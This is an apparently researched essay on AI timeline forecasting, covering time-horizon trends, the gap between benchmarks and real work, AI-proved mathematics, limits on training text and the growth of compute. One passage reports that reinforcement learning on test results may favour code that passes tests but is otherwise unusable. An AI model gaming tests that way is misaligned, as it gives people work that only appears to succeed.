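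The AI Futures Model sets its compute requirement by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the point where an AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues call such an AI an Automated Coder and guess the time horizon it would need.

METR's own extrapolation plots the horizon against calendar time, which works only while compute, staff and data keep growing as they have. The AI Futures team thinks there is a significant chance that this growth will slow, so it relates the horizon to effective compute instead. The date when AI reaches a given horizon then depends on how soon developers can reach the corresponding amount of effective compute.

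As a simplified example of the conversion, suppose that the time horizon and effective compute both grow tenfold a year, close to the recent estimates for each. The horizon is then proportional to effective compute. If today's horizon is 40 hours and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 520 hours, or three months of full-time work, it requires 13 times today's effective compute, which developers would reach in about 13 months. If it needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, it requires 50 times today's effective compute, which would take about 20 months.

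This example assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute. The AI Futures team thinks that later doublings should take less. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and a trend of equal doublings never reaches infinity. Redwood Research gives a mechanism, which is that an AI able to notice and repair its own mistakes can keep working on a task of any length. If the first doubling takes twice the effective compute, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, and each later one takes 10 per cent fewer orders than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take

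0.30 / (1 − 0.9) = 3 orders of magnitude

A thousandfold increase would then be enough for any task. The effect on nearer thresholds is small. The 520-hour horizon would need about 9 times today's effective compute instead of 13. Users of the model can choose either kind of trend, and its dates are sensitive to this setting, among others.

The rest of the model forecasts how fast effective compute will grow, which depends partly on how quickly researchers improve the software by running experiments. Better coding AI speeds up a company's experiments, but the company still has limited compute to run them on. The second stage therefore tracks what the team calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers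 unnecessary. In a third stage, AI systems improve themselves, and their progress speeds up or fades depending on whether their taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The model separates coding from research taste, so success at coding does not count as success at research. The team had much better data on coding, where METR's suite provides a trend, than on taste, where the team had to rely more on its own judgment.

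### Tidy tasks and real ones

Critics reply that even a work-like benchmark task comes with clear instructions, everything needed to complete it and a definite end, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the most detailed case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares forecasts based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks inside their own companies. He estimates METR-style horizons for the companies' models from a combined index of benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, these estimates are 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times longer than the horizon on Google's.

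Naam gives an estimated 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about twelve minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks are not as low. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That figure is consistent with a 50 per cent horizon of two or three hours, which is still less than a tenth of the working-week horizon on METR's suite.

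Several things could make the real gap smaller than these comparisons suggest. Naam's estimates for METR's suite are conversions from other benchmarks, not direct measurements by METR. Some of the tasks researchers give an AI may be impossible, an objection Naam acknowledges and tries to answer. People also fail at real tasks, or do something other than what a colleague wanted, so a 100 per cent success rate is not the right standard. Early in 2026, Redwood Research estimated that the gap between METR's suite and randomly chosen internal tasks was only a factor of two or three, and did not think it was growing quickly.

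Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. In the simplified example, where the horizon grows tenfold a year, a constant threefold gap delays a forecast by about six months and a constant 33-fold gap by about a year and a half. A forecaster can allow for either by choosing a higher threshold on METR's scale. But Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If the horizon on real work is three hours and has to reach 520 hours, this takes a little over two years at tenfold growth a year and nearly five at threefold growth. A few months of data from one company cannot establish which rate will last, but they are a good reason not to assume that the two horizons will grow at the same rate.

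A separate problem is that automatic grading may accept work that nobody can use. SWE-bench, a common software test, gives a model a real fault to fix and then runs the project's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If half of all passing solutions were unusable whatever the length of the task, the usable success rate could never exceed 50 per cent, and there would be no 50 per cent horizon.

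That calculation is too harsh for most purposes, because a maintainer can send a change back with comments, and an untidy solution that works may need only a short revision. But the missing qualities, such as readability, are hard to score automatically. Reinforcement learning on test results doesn't reward them, and it may favour solutions that pass the tests at the expense of everything else.

### Where nobody has an answer key

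The gap between test results and usable work is larger when the work has no agreed right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing AI evaluations is part of METR's own work, so the first task comes close to directly testing whether AI can do research.

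In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. This challenges the last step in Barnett's reasoning, from a capable AI to a transformed economy, more than it challenges any estimate of compute.

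Redwood Research's experiments support the idea of a large gap between AI performance on training-like tasks and on real work. On large software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas, the 50 per cent horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. Redwood had expected it to be four times longer. METR can also grade most of its tasks automatically, but an AI often cannot check its own answer while it works on them. Redwood concluded that performance drops most when the AI loses this ability to check itself, and drops less from there to tasks that even the developer finds hard to grade.

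Judgment has also improved, but more slowly. Redwood suggests that judgment depends mostly on the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, except in fields where developers have done a lot of reinforcement learning. It estimates that this first stage progresses two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If that is right, the gap between coding skill and judgment will widen even as both improve. Models would then master open-ended work later than the coding trend suggests, and forecasts of transformative AI would have to allow for that delay.

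AI can also speed up research before it has good judgment, because people can supply the ideas. Redwood notes that much progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting research, so fast engineers with mediocre taste would still be very useful. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its AI can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

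The evidence closest to the forecasters' question comes from inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This was so far ahead of the AI Futures team's expectations that they moved their forecasts earlier. If the estimate is right, skill learned in training has already carried over substantially to real research, despite the poor results on judgment tasks.

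However, outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. The finding concerns AI research, where much of the work is software and most experiments run on computers, so it is weaker evidence about biology or management.

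### Mathematics as a test of discovery

Mathematics offers the clearest test of the claim that models cannot go beyond their training data, because an open problem has no published solution for a model to repeat. Critics doubted the early examples. In September 2026, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender wrote in MIT Technology Review (in the Japanese edition, *主張：「超知能」近づく？*) that experts who examined AI's mathematical results had found them less novel than they looked.

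The results of the following months are much harder to explain away. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a type of transformation of that space, must map some smaller part of the space, other than the single point zero, into itself. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such part. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

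The other result, VP ≠ VNP, is a proof that something is impossible, so it could not have come from trying one construction after another, as a counterexample might in principle. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers like the determinant but without the minus signs. The proof shows that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with versions for the proof checker Lean.

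These proofs refute the claim that a model can only restate what earlier papers contain. Sceptics can still say that the model combined known techniques in a new way, but most human mathematicians do the same, and for a forecast it matters only that the model produced the proofs. The proofs also support Barnett's suggestion that models learn to do what writers do, although the developers did not rely on text prediction alone.

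The success rate matters too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. This is an impressive result for mathematics, because a proof checker can easily confirm a correct argument and the failures do no harm.

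The same rate would be far less useful in a field without such a checker. Suppose a model confidently answers 100 research questions and gets 9 right, and expert reviewers accept every right answer and one in ten of the wrong ones. The reviewers end up with 9 right answers and about 9 wrong ones, and cannot tell which are which. A biologist may have to run 18 experiments, each taking months, to separate them. The model's ability to make discoveries is the same in both cases, but in biology most of the work of confirming them remains.

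The mathematical results are therefore most relevant to fields where answers are easy to check, such as software and parts of computer science. Elsewhere, the benefit should depend on how often the model is right and how hard its answers are to check. A more reliable model would need less checking, and a better simulation could replace some experiments. But neither proof required measuring the physical world, and people had posed both questions long before. Barnett accepted the objection that research requires acting on the world, and it still applies to the sciences that depend on experiments.

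## Will training data run out first?

Compute-based forecasts assume that developers can find as much training data as their computers can process. Critics object that people have written a limited amount of text, and that AI companies may use it up before they can afford the compute that transformative AI requires.

### Why text is a limit

In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, increasing the model's size, N, reduces only the term A/N^α. If the number of training tokens, D, stays the same, the loss, L, cannot fall below E + B/D^β. For example, Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and has about 0.25 nats of reducible loss. About 0.16 of that comes from the limited amount of text and would remain even if the model were infinitely large.

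Developers therefore need more text as their models grow. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

A hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. The table compares the resulting amounts with 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of public human-written text.

| Training compute | Tokens needed | Compared with the stock |
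|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 18 trillion | 6% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 180 trillion | 61% |
| 10^29 FLOP | 580 trillion | 1.9 times |
| 6 × 10^30 FLOP (Direct Approach example, refitted constants) | 4,500 trillion | 15 times |
| 10^33 FLOP (the same, published constants) | 58,000 trillion | 190 times |

Kim, Kotha and colleagues say in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that training compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows 3 per cent a year. If models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, fourfold growth in compute doubles the amount of text needed each year.

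### How much text is there?

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens comes from *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allowed for uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion. They judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of this text without making their models much worse. They then adjusted the total upwards because models can be trained on the same text several times. The final estimate has a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

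"Will We Run Out of Data?" projects that the largest training sets will match the stock of public human-written text in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. Training at that point would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The date would be about a year earlier if developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, as they often do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. But a developer who wanted the most capable model could choose not to do this.

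In the first version of the paper, published in 2022, Epoch (now Epoch AI) predicted that high-quality text would run out around 2024 and low-quality text between 2032 and 2040. Villalobos and colleagues explained in 2024 that their new date was much later partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text five times larger. Experiments with repeated text raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The failed prediction is a reason to be cautious about the new one, although nobody can make the same two corrections again.

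The estimate has changed little since then. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and says that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), still uses 300 trillion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which is close to Epoch's 2022 estimate. Developers have already trained on more than that. The Chinese model Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on openly licensed training data.

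Estimates of how fast training sets grow range from 2.4-fold a year, in the paper by Villalobos and colleagues, to 3.7-fold, on a data page from Epoch AI. At those rates, training sets would grow from Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens in 2025 to 300 trillion between the end of 2026 and the second half of 2027. Demand may be growing more slowly, however. Developers now use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which needs little human text. Anthropic also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year used under 10^26 FLOP.

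Developers could keep improving models after the text ran out by making them larger. Under the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model limited to 300 trillion tokens needs only about 8 per cent more compute to match a 10^29 FLOP run that had ample text. Matching a 10^30 FLOP run takes ten times more, and no amount of compute can match a run above about 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues also found that larger models bring gains, worth about two orders of magnitude of compute, before a plateau. At the plateau for 300 trillion tokens, the model has about 0.011 nats of reducible loss left, or 0.036 with the published constants. The Direct Approach example allows only 0.0088, so if the formula is right, human text alone cannot get a model to that level.

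### Training on the same text again

The simplest reply is to repeat the text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to nine billion parameters. A large model that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted the formula

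D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. The constant R* came out at about 15. Four passes are therefore worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes about 10.5 times, while even endless repetition is worth no more than 16 times.

This formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with repetition, which happens when the model memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to Hoffmann's law. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the model's size relative to its unique text. P is a constant that depends on how developers train the model.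 The researchers then used each law to choose the best way to spend 2 × 10^19 FLOP on 500 million unique tokens, and trained the models it recommended. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

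In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs that repeated text with runs on fresh text. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh ones. At around 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes, so five passes over a text helped about as much as one pass over three times as much fresh text. With a fixed supply of text, the loss stopped improving near that point, and further compute made it worse.

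A threefold gain from repeating data is within the two- to fivefold range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Their figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so adding a further gain for it would count it twice.

Repetition may also raise the loss too much for the Direct Approach, even when the increase is small for ordinary purposes. The 0.5 per cent increase that Muennighoff and colleagues measured is about 0.01 nats if the loss is around 2, which is more than the 0.0088 nats in the example. According to Chai and Xiong's formula, the penalty for a given number of passes barely changes as models grow, if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. A model that had read all its text four times would then fail the imitation test however large it was. But they fitted the formula to models with at most 361 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation.

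### Getting more from scarce text

Some of the damage from repeating training text comes from settings that developers chose when text was plentiful. One is weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorizing. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut the penalty from repetition by about 70 per cent.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards a limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the limit further. The best combination of these methods needed 5.17 times less text than the usual method, even though the usual method also trained on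 its text more than once.

Researchers disagree about what happens to very large models when text is limited. In Bryant and Liu's formula, for any fixed amount of text, models above a certain size get worse as they grow, even with unlimited compute. The formula applies to one way of training, and Kim and colleagues avoided the decline by changing the settings as their models grew. But better settings do not remove the floor that limited text puts on loss. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned their settings for scarce text and found that having less text hurt large models more than small ones. Hoffmann's law predicts the same increase in loss for both, so it may understate the problem for forecasters.

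If the fivefold saving held at 300 trillion tokens, the stock of text would support a training run 27 times larger, because compute grows with the square of the text. That is about two and a half years of growth in training compute at fourfold a year. However, the experiment used about a millionth as much text, and the method saves text by using far more compute on each token.

### Text written by models

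Developers could also train on AI-generated text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Usage has probably grown since.

The main worry is model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the output of the previous one and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one passage in a million and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly, there is a 37 per cent chance that a million passages written by the model will not contain the fact. A new model trained only on those passages could not learn it. Villalobos and colleagues note that keeping human text in the mixture and using more varied training data both reduce the problem.

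AI-written text may also contaminate what developers collect from the web. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi, 2025) cites estimates that 74 per cent of new web pages contain AI-generated material and that 30 to 40 per cent of the active web is synthetic. A page with some AI-generated material can still be mostly human-written, and developers can keep using older collections. Still, the estimates suggest that the stock of human text is growing more slowly than the web.

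Synthetic text can help even when it adds no new facts. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, then used its output to help train a second model of the same design, which reached a lower loss. The second model presumably learned more from the same original text. This gain must have a limit, because a model can only write about what it has learned or can work out. According to The Living Library's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report, synthetic data have not yet proved a full substitute for real data in the first stage of training.

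### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the web's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as about 30 tokens. They concluded that this was not enough to prevent a shortage. *AI in 2030*, however, says that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more. A tenfold increase would support 100 times as much compute, enough for over three years of growth at fourfold a year.

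These figures depend on how many tokens an image counts for, which is partly a convention. There is also little evidence that a token of video teaches a model as much about science or programming as a token of text, which matters more for forecasters. Material from other fields can help, though. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into ordinary text was as useful as doubling the amount of text, even for tasks that involved no programming.

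Private text is another large reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, which would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would get much of it, because training on private messages would violate people's privacy and rival companies hold the data. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

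### Data from solving tasks

The strongest reply to the data objection is that models can also generate training data by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. According to *AI in 2030*, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them. Wrong solutions fail the check, so errors do not build up as they do when models train on each other's unchecked output.

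*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests that data from such interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage relatively smoothly. willdepue is less confident and says that developers are also running out of difficult problems to train on. However, he estimates that AI companies pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data and expects this to exceed $100 billion by 2030, which suggests that they can still buy more.

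Developers can partly make up for a shortage of text by using more compute to generate data. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a model writes ten solutions for each one that passes a check, and another model of the same size trains on the successful one, each useful token takes 26 FLOP per parameter, more than four times the usual amount. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would push back a forecast date by about a year, which is much less serious than a hard limit on data. But this method works only where someone can check the answers, so developers may have plenty of data for mathematics and programming and too little for management or biology.

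### Does more text help with science?

Readers of Barnett's post had objected that more web text may lower the average loss without improving scientific ability. Xu and colleagues examined where a lower loss comes from. They trained models to also predict text with random tokens hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, and then looked at the tokens whose prediction improved most. Of these tokens, about 63 per cent continued a word or part of a word, 16 per cent were in foreign or transliterated text, and 12 per cent were punctuation. The correct token was often as simple as "and" or a comma, and was hard to predict only because the text before it was unusual or garbled.

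Although none of this looks like scientific reasoning, the same model also did better on six of eight ability measures, including a 2.2-point gain on a test of science questions. So the average loss may not show where a model has improved, but a lower loss on web text may still come with some improvement elsewhere.

Text quality matters. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best results came from keeping only a tenth of a web collection, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating that tenth. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues used repetition and averaging to get better results from 4 billion tokens than the standard method got from 73 billion.

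The total stock of text is a poor measure of the data limit because it can make the limit seem either too close or too far away. If most web text adds little, running out of it matters less than the exhaustion dates suggest. But expert material is much scarcer than text overall. Epoch's 2022 estimate of high-quality text included only about five trillion tokens from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. willdepue argues that current models are weakest where the necessary knowledge is private or unwritten, and that the speed of automation will depend on how fast developers can collect it. Learning more efficiently from existing text would not supply this missing knowledge.

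### How forecasts treat data

Most compute-based forecasts have no separate term for data. Epoch AI multiplies investment, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress in its condition for transformative AI, and Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold annual growth in effective compute from the same three factors. Both calculations assume that developers will have useful data to train on. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2023 that there was a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

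*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assumes that progress in data is proportional to algorithmic progress. Lifland wrote that data could constrain progress more or less than the model assumes. He guessed that modelling data properly would make the forecast a little later, at least if synthetic data proved hard to rely on. This was one reason he set his own median later than the model's. A forecaster who added a data term would also have to adjust the term for algorithmic progress, because some of that progress consists of learning more from the same text.

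The more compute transformative AI requires, the more this omission matters. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year from 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, they will reach the 300-trillion-token limit in early 2029, at about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs less compute than that can ignore the shortage of text, but one who accepts the Direct Approach's 10^33 FLOP is assuming that developers will find or generate about 190 times as much good training material as people have put on the public web.

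## Can the supply of compute keep growing?

Forecasters who put transformative AI 20 or 30 years away assume that the largest training runs will keep growing until then. Critics object that every source of this growth has a limit.

### Where the growth comes from

The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the speed each one achieves, times the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed. If 100,000 of them run at 40 per cent of full speed for 100 days (8.6 million seconds), they perform

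10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

A developer can increase training compute by spending more on chips, by buying chips that perform more FLOP per dollar, or by running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. Some of the extra spending goes to longer training runs, whose length has also grown about 1.4-fold a year.

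The length of runs probably has the nearest ceiling. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. An earlier start allows more training, but on older chips and with older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length t is proportional to

t × e^(−gt)

which is highest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips' performance per dollar 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, and the best length about 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

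### The dispute over chip prices

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years and then stop falling. Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, objected that over the previous decade it had halved only about every 3.5 years. The two rates give very different results after 50 years:

2^(50/2.5) = 2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

2^(50/3.5) ≈ 2^14.3 ≈ 20,000

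Barnett blamed the slowdown mainly on the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chips could run faster without overheating. He thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. Forecasters in the XPT also expected slower growth than Cotra did.

Cotra had known about the slower trend and had chosen a rate between it and the older, faster one. One reason was that the faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived several changes in chip technology. The other was that an adviser had told her Nvidia's newest chip was a large improvement on the one before. Barnett thought both reasons were weak, especially the second.

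A fiftyfold difference in prices after 50 years has a limited effect on the forecast, because the forecast date usually comes sooner and falling prices are only one source of growth in compute. In the worked example with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, raising the time prices take to halve from 2.5 years to 3.5 lowers Cotra's later growth rate from about 2.5-fold a year to 2.3-fold, which delays the date by about three years.

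Prices have since fallen faster than Barnett expected. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A few years of data that include one such jump are not enough to establish the rate over 50 years.

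The answer also depends on the type of computation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) examines chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit calculations and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones, while their prices doubled about every five years. Performance per dollar therefore doubled roughly every 2.0 years for 16-bit calculations (1/1.43 − 1/5.03 ≈ 1/2.0) and every 2.5 years for 32-bit ones. For the 64-bit calculations common in scientific computing, it took about 3.5 years or longer to double. AI training can use the shorter numbers, so its costs have fallen faster than those of computing in general. A commenter on Barnett's post had suggested this, but did not expect specialisation to keep the trend faster permanently. Halving the length of the numbers can roughly double the speed, but developers cannot keep shortening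 them indefinitely.

The same study found that memory has improved more slowly, with its size and bandwidth (the rate at which it delivers data to the processor) doubling about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, 16-bit speed would grow about 130-fold over a decade and bandwidth only eightfold. A chip that spends more time waiting for data reaches less of its advertised speed, so forecasts based on advertised speeds may overstate the gain.

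### Factory costs and Moore's law

Another commenter on Barnett's post, who worked in a related industry, pointed to the rising cost of chip factories. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. In 2020, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened a factory that cost $17 billion, and world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1 per cent of world output by about 2047, which is within the range of dates that Cotra's model covers. It would cost the world's entire output by about 2080.

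The reply is that more expensive factories also produce more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. If money ran short, chipmakers could perhaps build cheaper factories that produced less, but the commenter doubted that this would work well. A machine that prints the finest circuits costs about €150 million and uses a laser to turn droplets of tin into plasma. A weaker laser would produce no plasma at all, so chipmakers couldn't use one to get a cheaper, slower machine. Stacking transistors in layers doesn't avoid the problem, since each layer needs its own passes through the machines. These arguments make 50 more years of steadily falling prices doubtful, but they matter much less to a forecast that depends on only ten years of them.

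According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made the broader objection that Cotra's model essentially repackaged the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the name for falling computing prices in general. If the trend continues for long enough, nostalgebraist argued, developers can eventually afford even a simulation of evolution, so the details of the anchors hardly matter. Alexander replied that every forecast depends on background conditions, and that Cotra's was still useful because it calculated when there would be enough compute.

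Nostalgebraist's objection is partly right about the distant future. Cotra's model gave a 34 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100 with no improvement in hardware, compared with 78 per cent under her own assumptions, so more than half of the long-run probability depends on cheaper computing. Cheaper computing matters less over shorter periods. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and falling prices account for only about a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from spending. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise identifies larger numbers of chips as the most significant driver since 2018. Cotra and Davidson predicted both spending and prices fairly well, and their largest error was in algorithmic progress.

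### How fast supply is growing in 2026

The total supply of AI chips and the size of the largest training run have grown at different rates. The table gives estimates from *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch AI's records of the largest sites by computing capacity.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of all AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
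| Compute of the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |

The growth of supply has already slowed since 2023, when chip sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

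The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. If those two start at 20 per cent and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, their share reaches about 80 per cent within five years. But by November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that total capacity had grown only 2.6-fold over the previous year. At that rate, they would reach 80 per cent in a little over three years. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the world's.

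The fivefold trend may already be weakening. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely disclose these figures now, so larger runs may have gone unreported. Developers may also have spent their compute on serving customers, experiments and reinforcement learning instead of a single larger run.

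Developers already have enough machines for a larger training run than any yet known. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, it could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months, nearly 30 times the compute of Grok 4. Meta plans a site with the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million H100s by then. Developers can also spread a run across several sites to use more compute than the largest one provides.

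### Power, parts and time

Power limits the size of a single site. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reported in 2025 that the first Colossus data centre relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough electricity. The largest sites now need nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. If the power needed by the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach ten gigawatts by about 2029. Computing capacity has grown faster than power use because chips have become more efficient.

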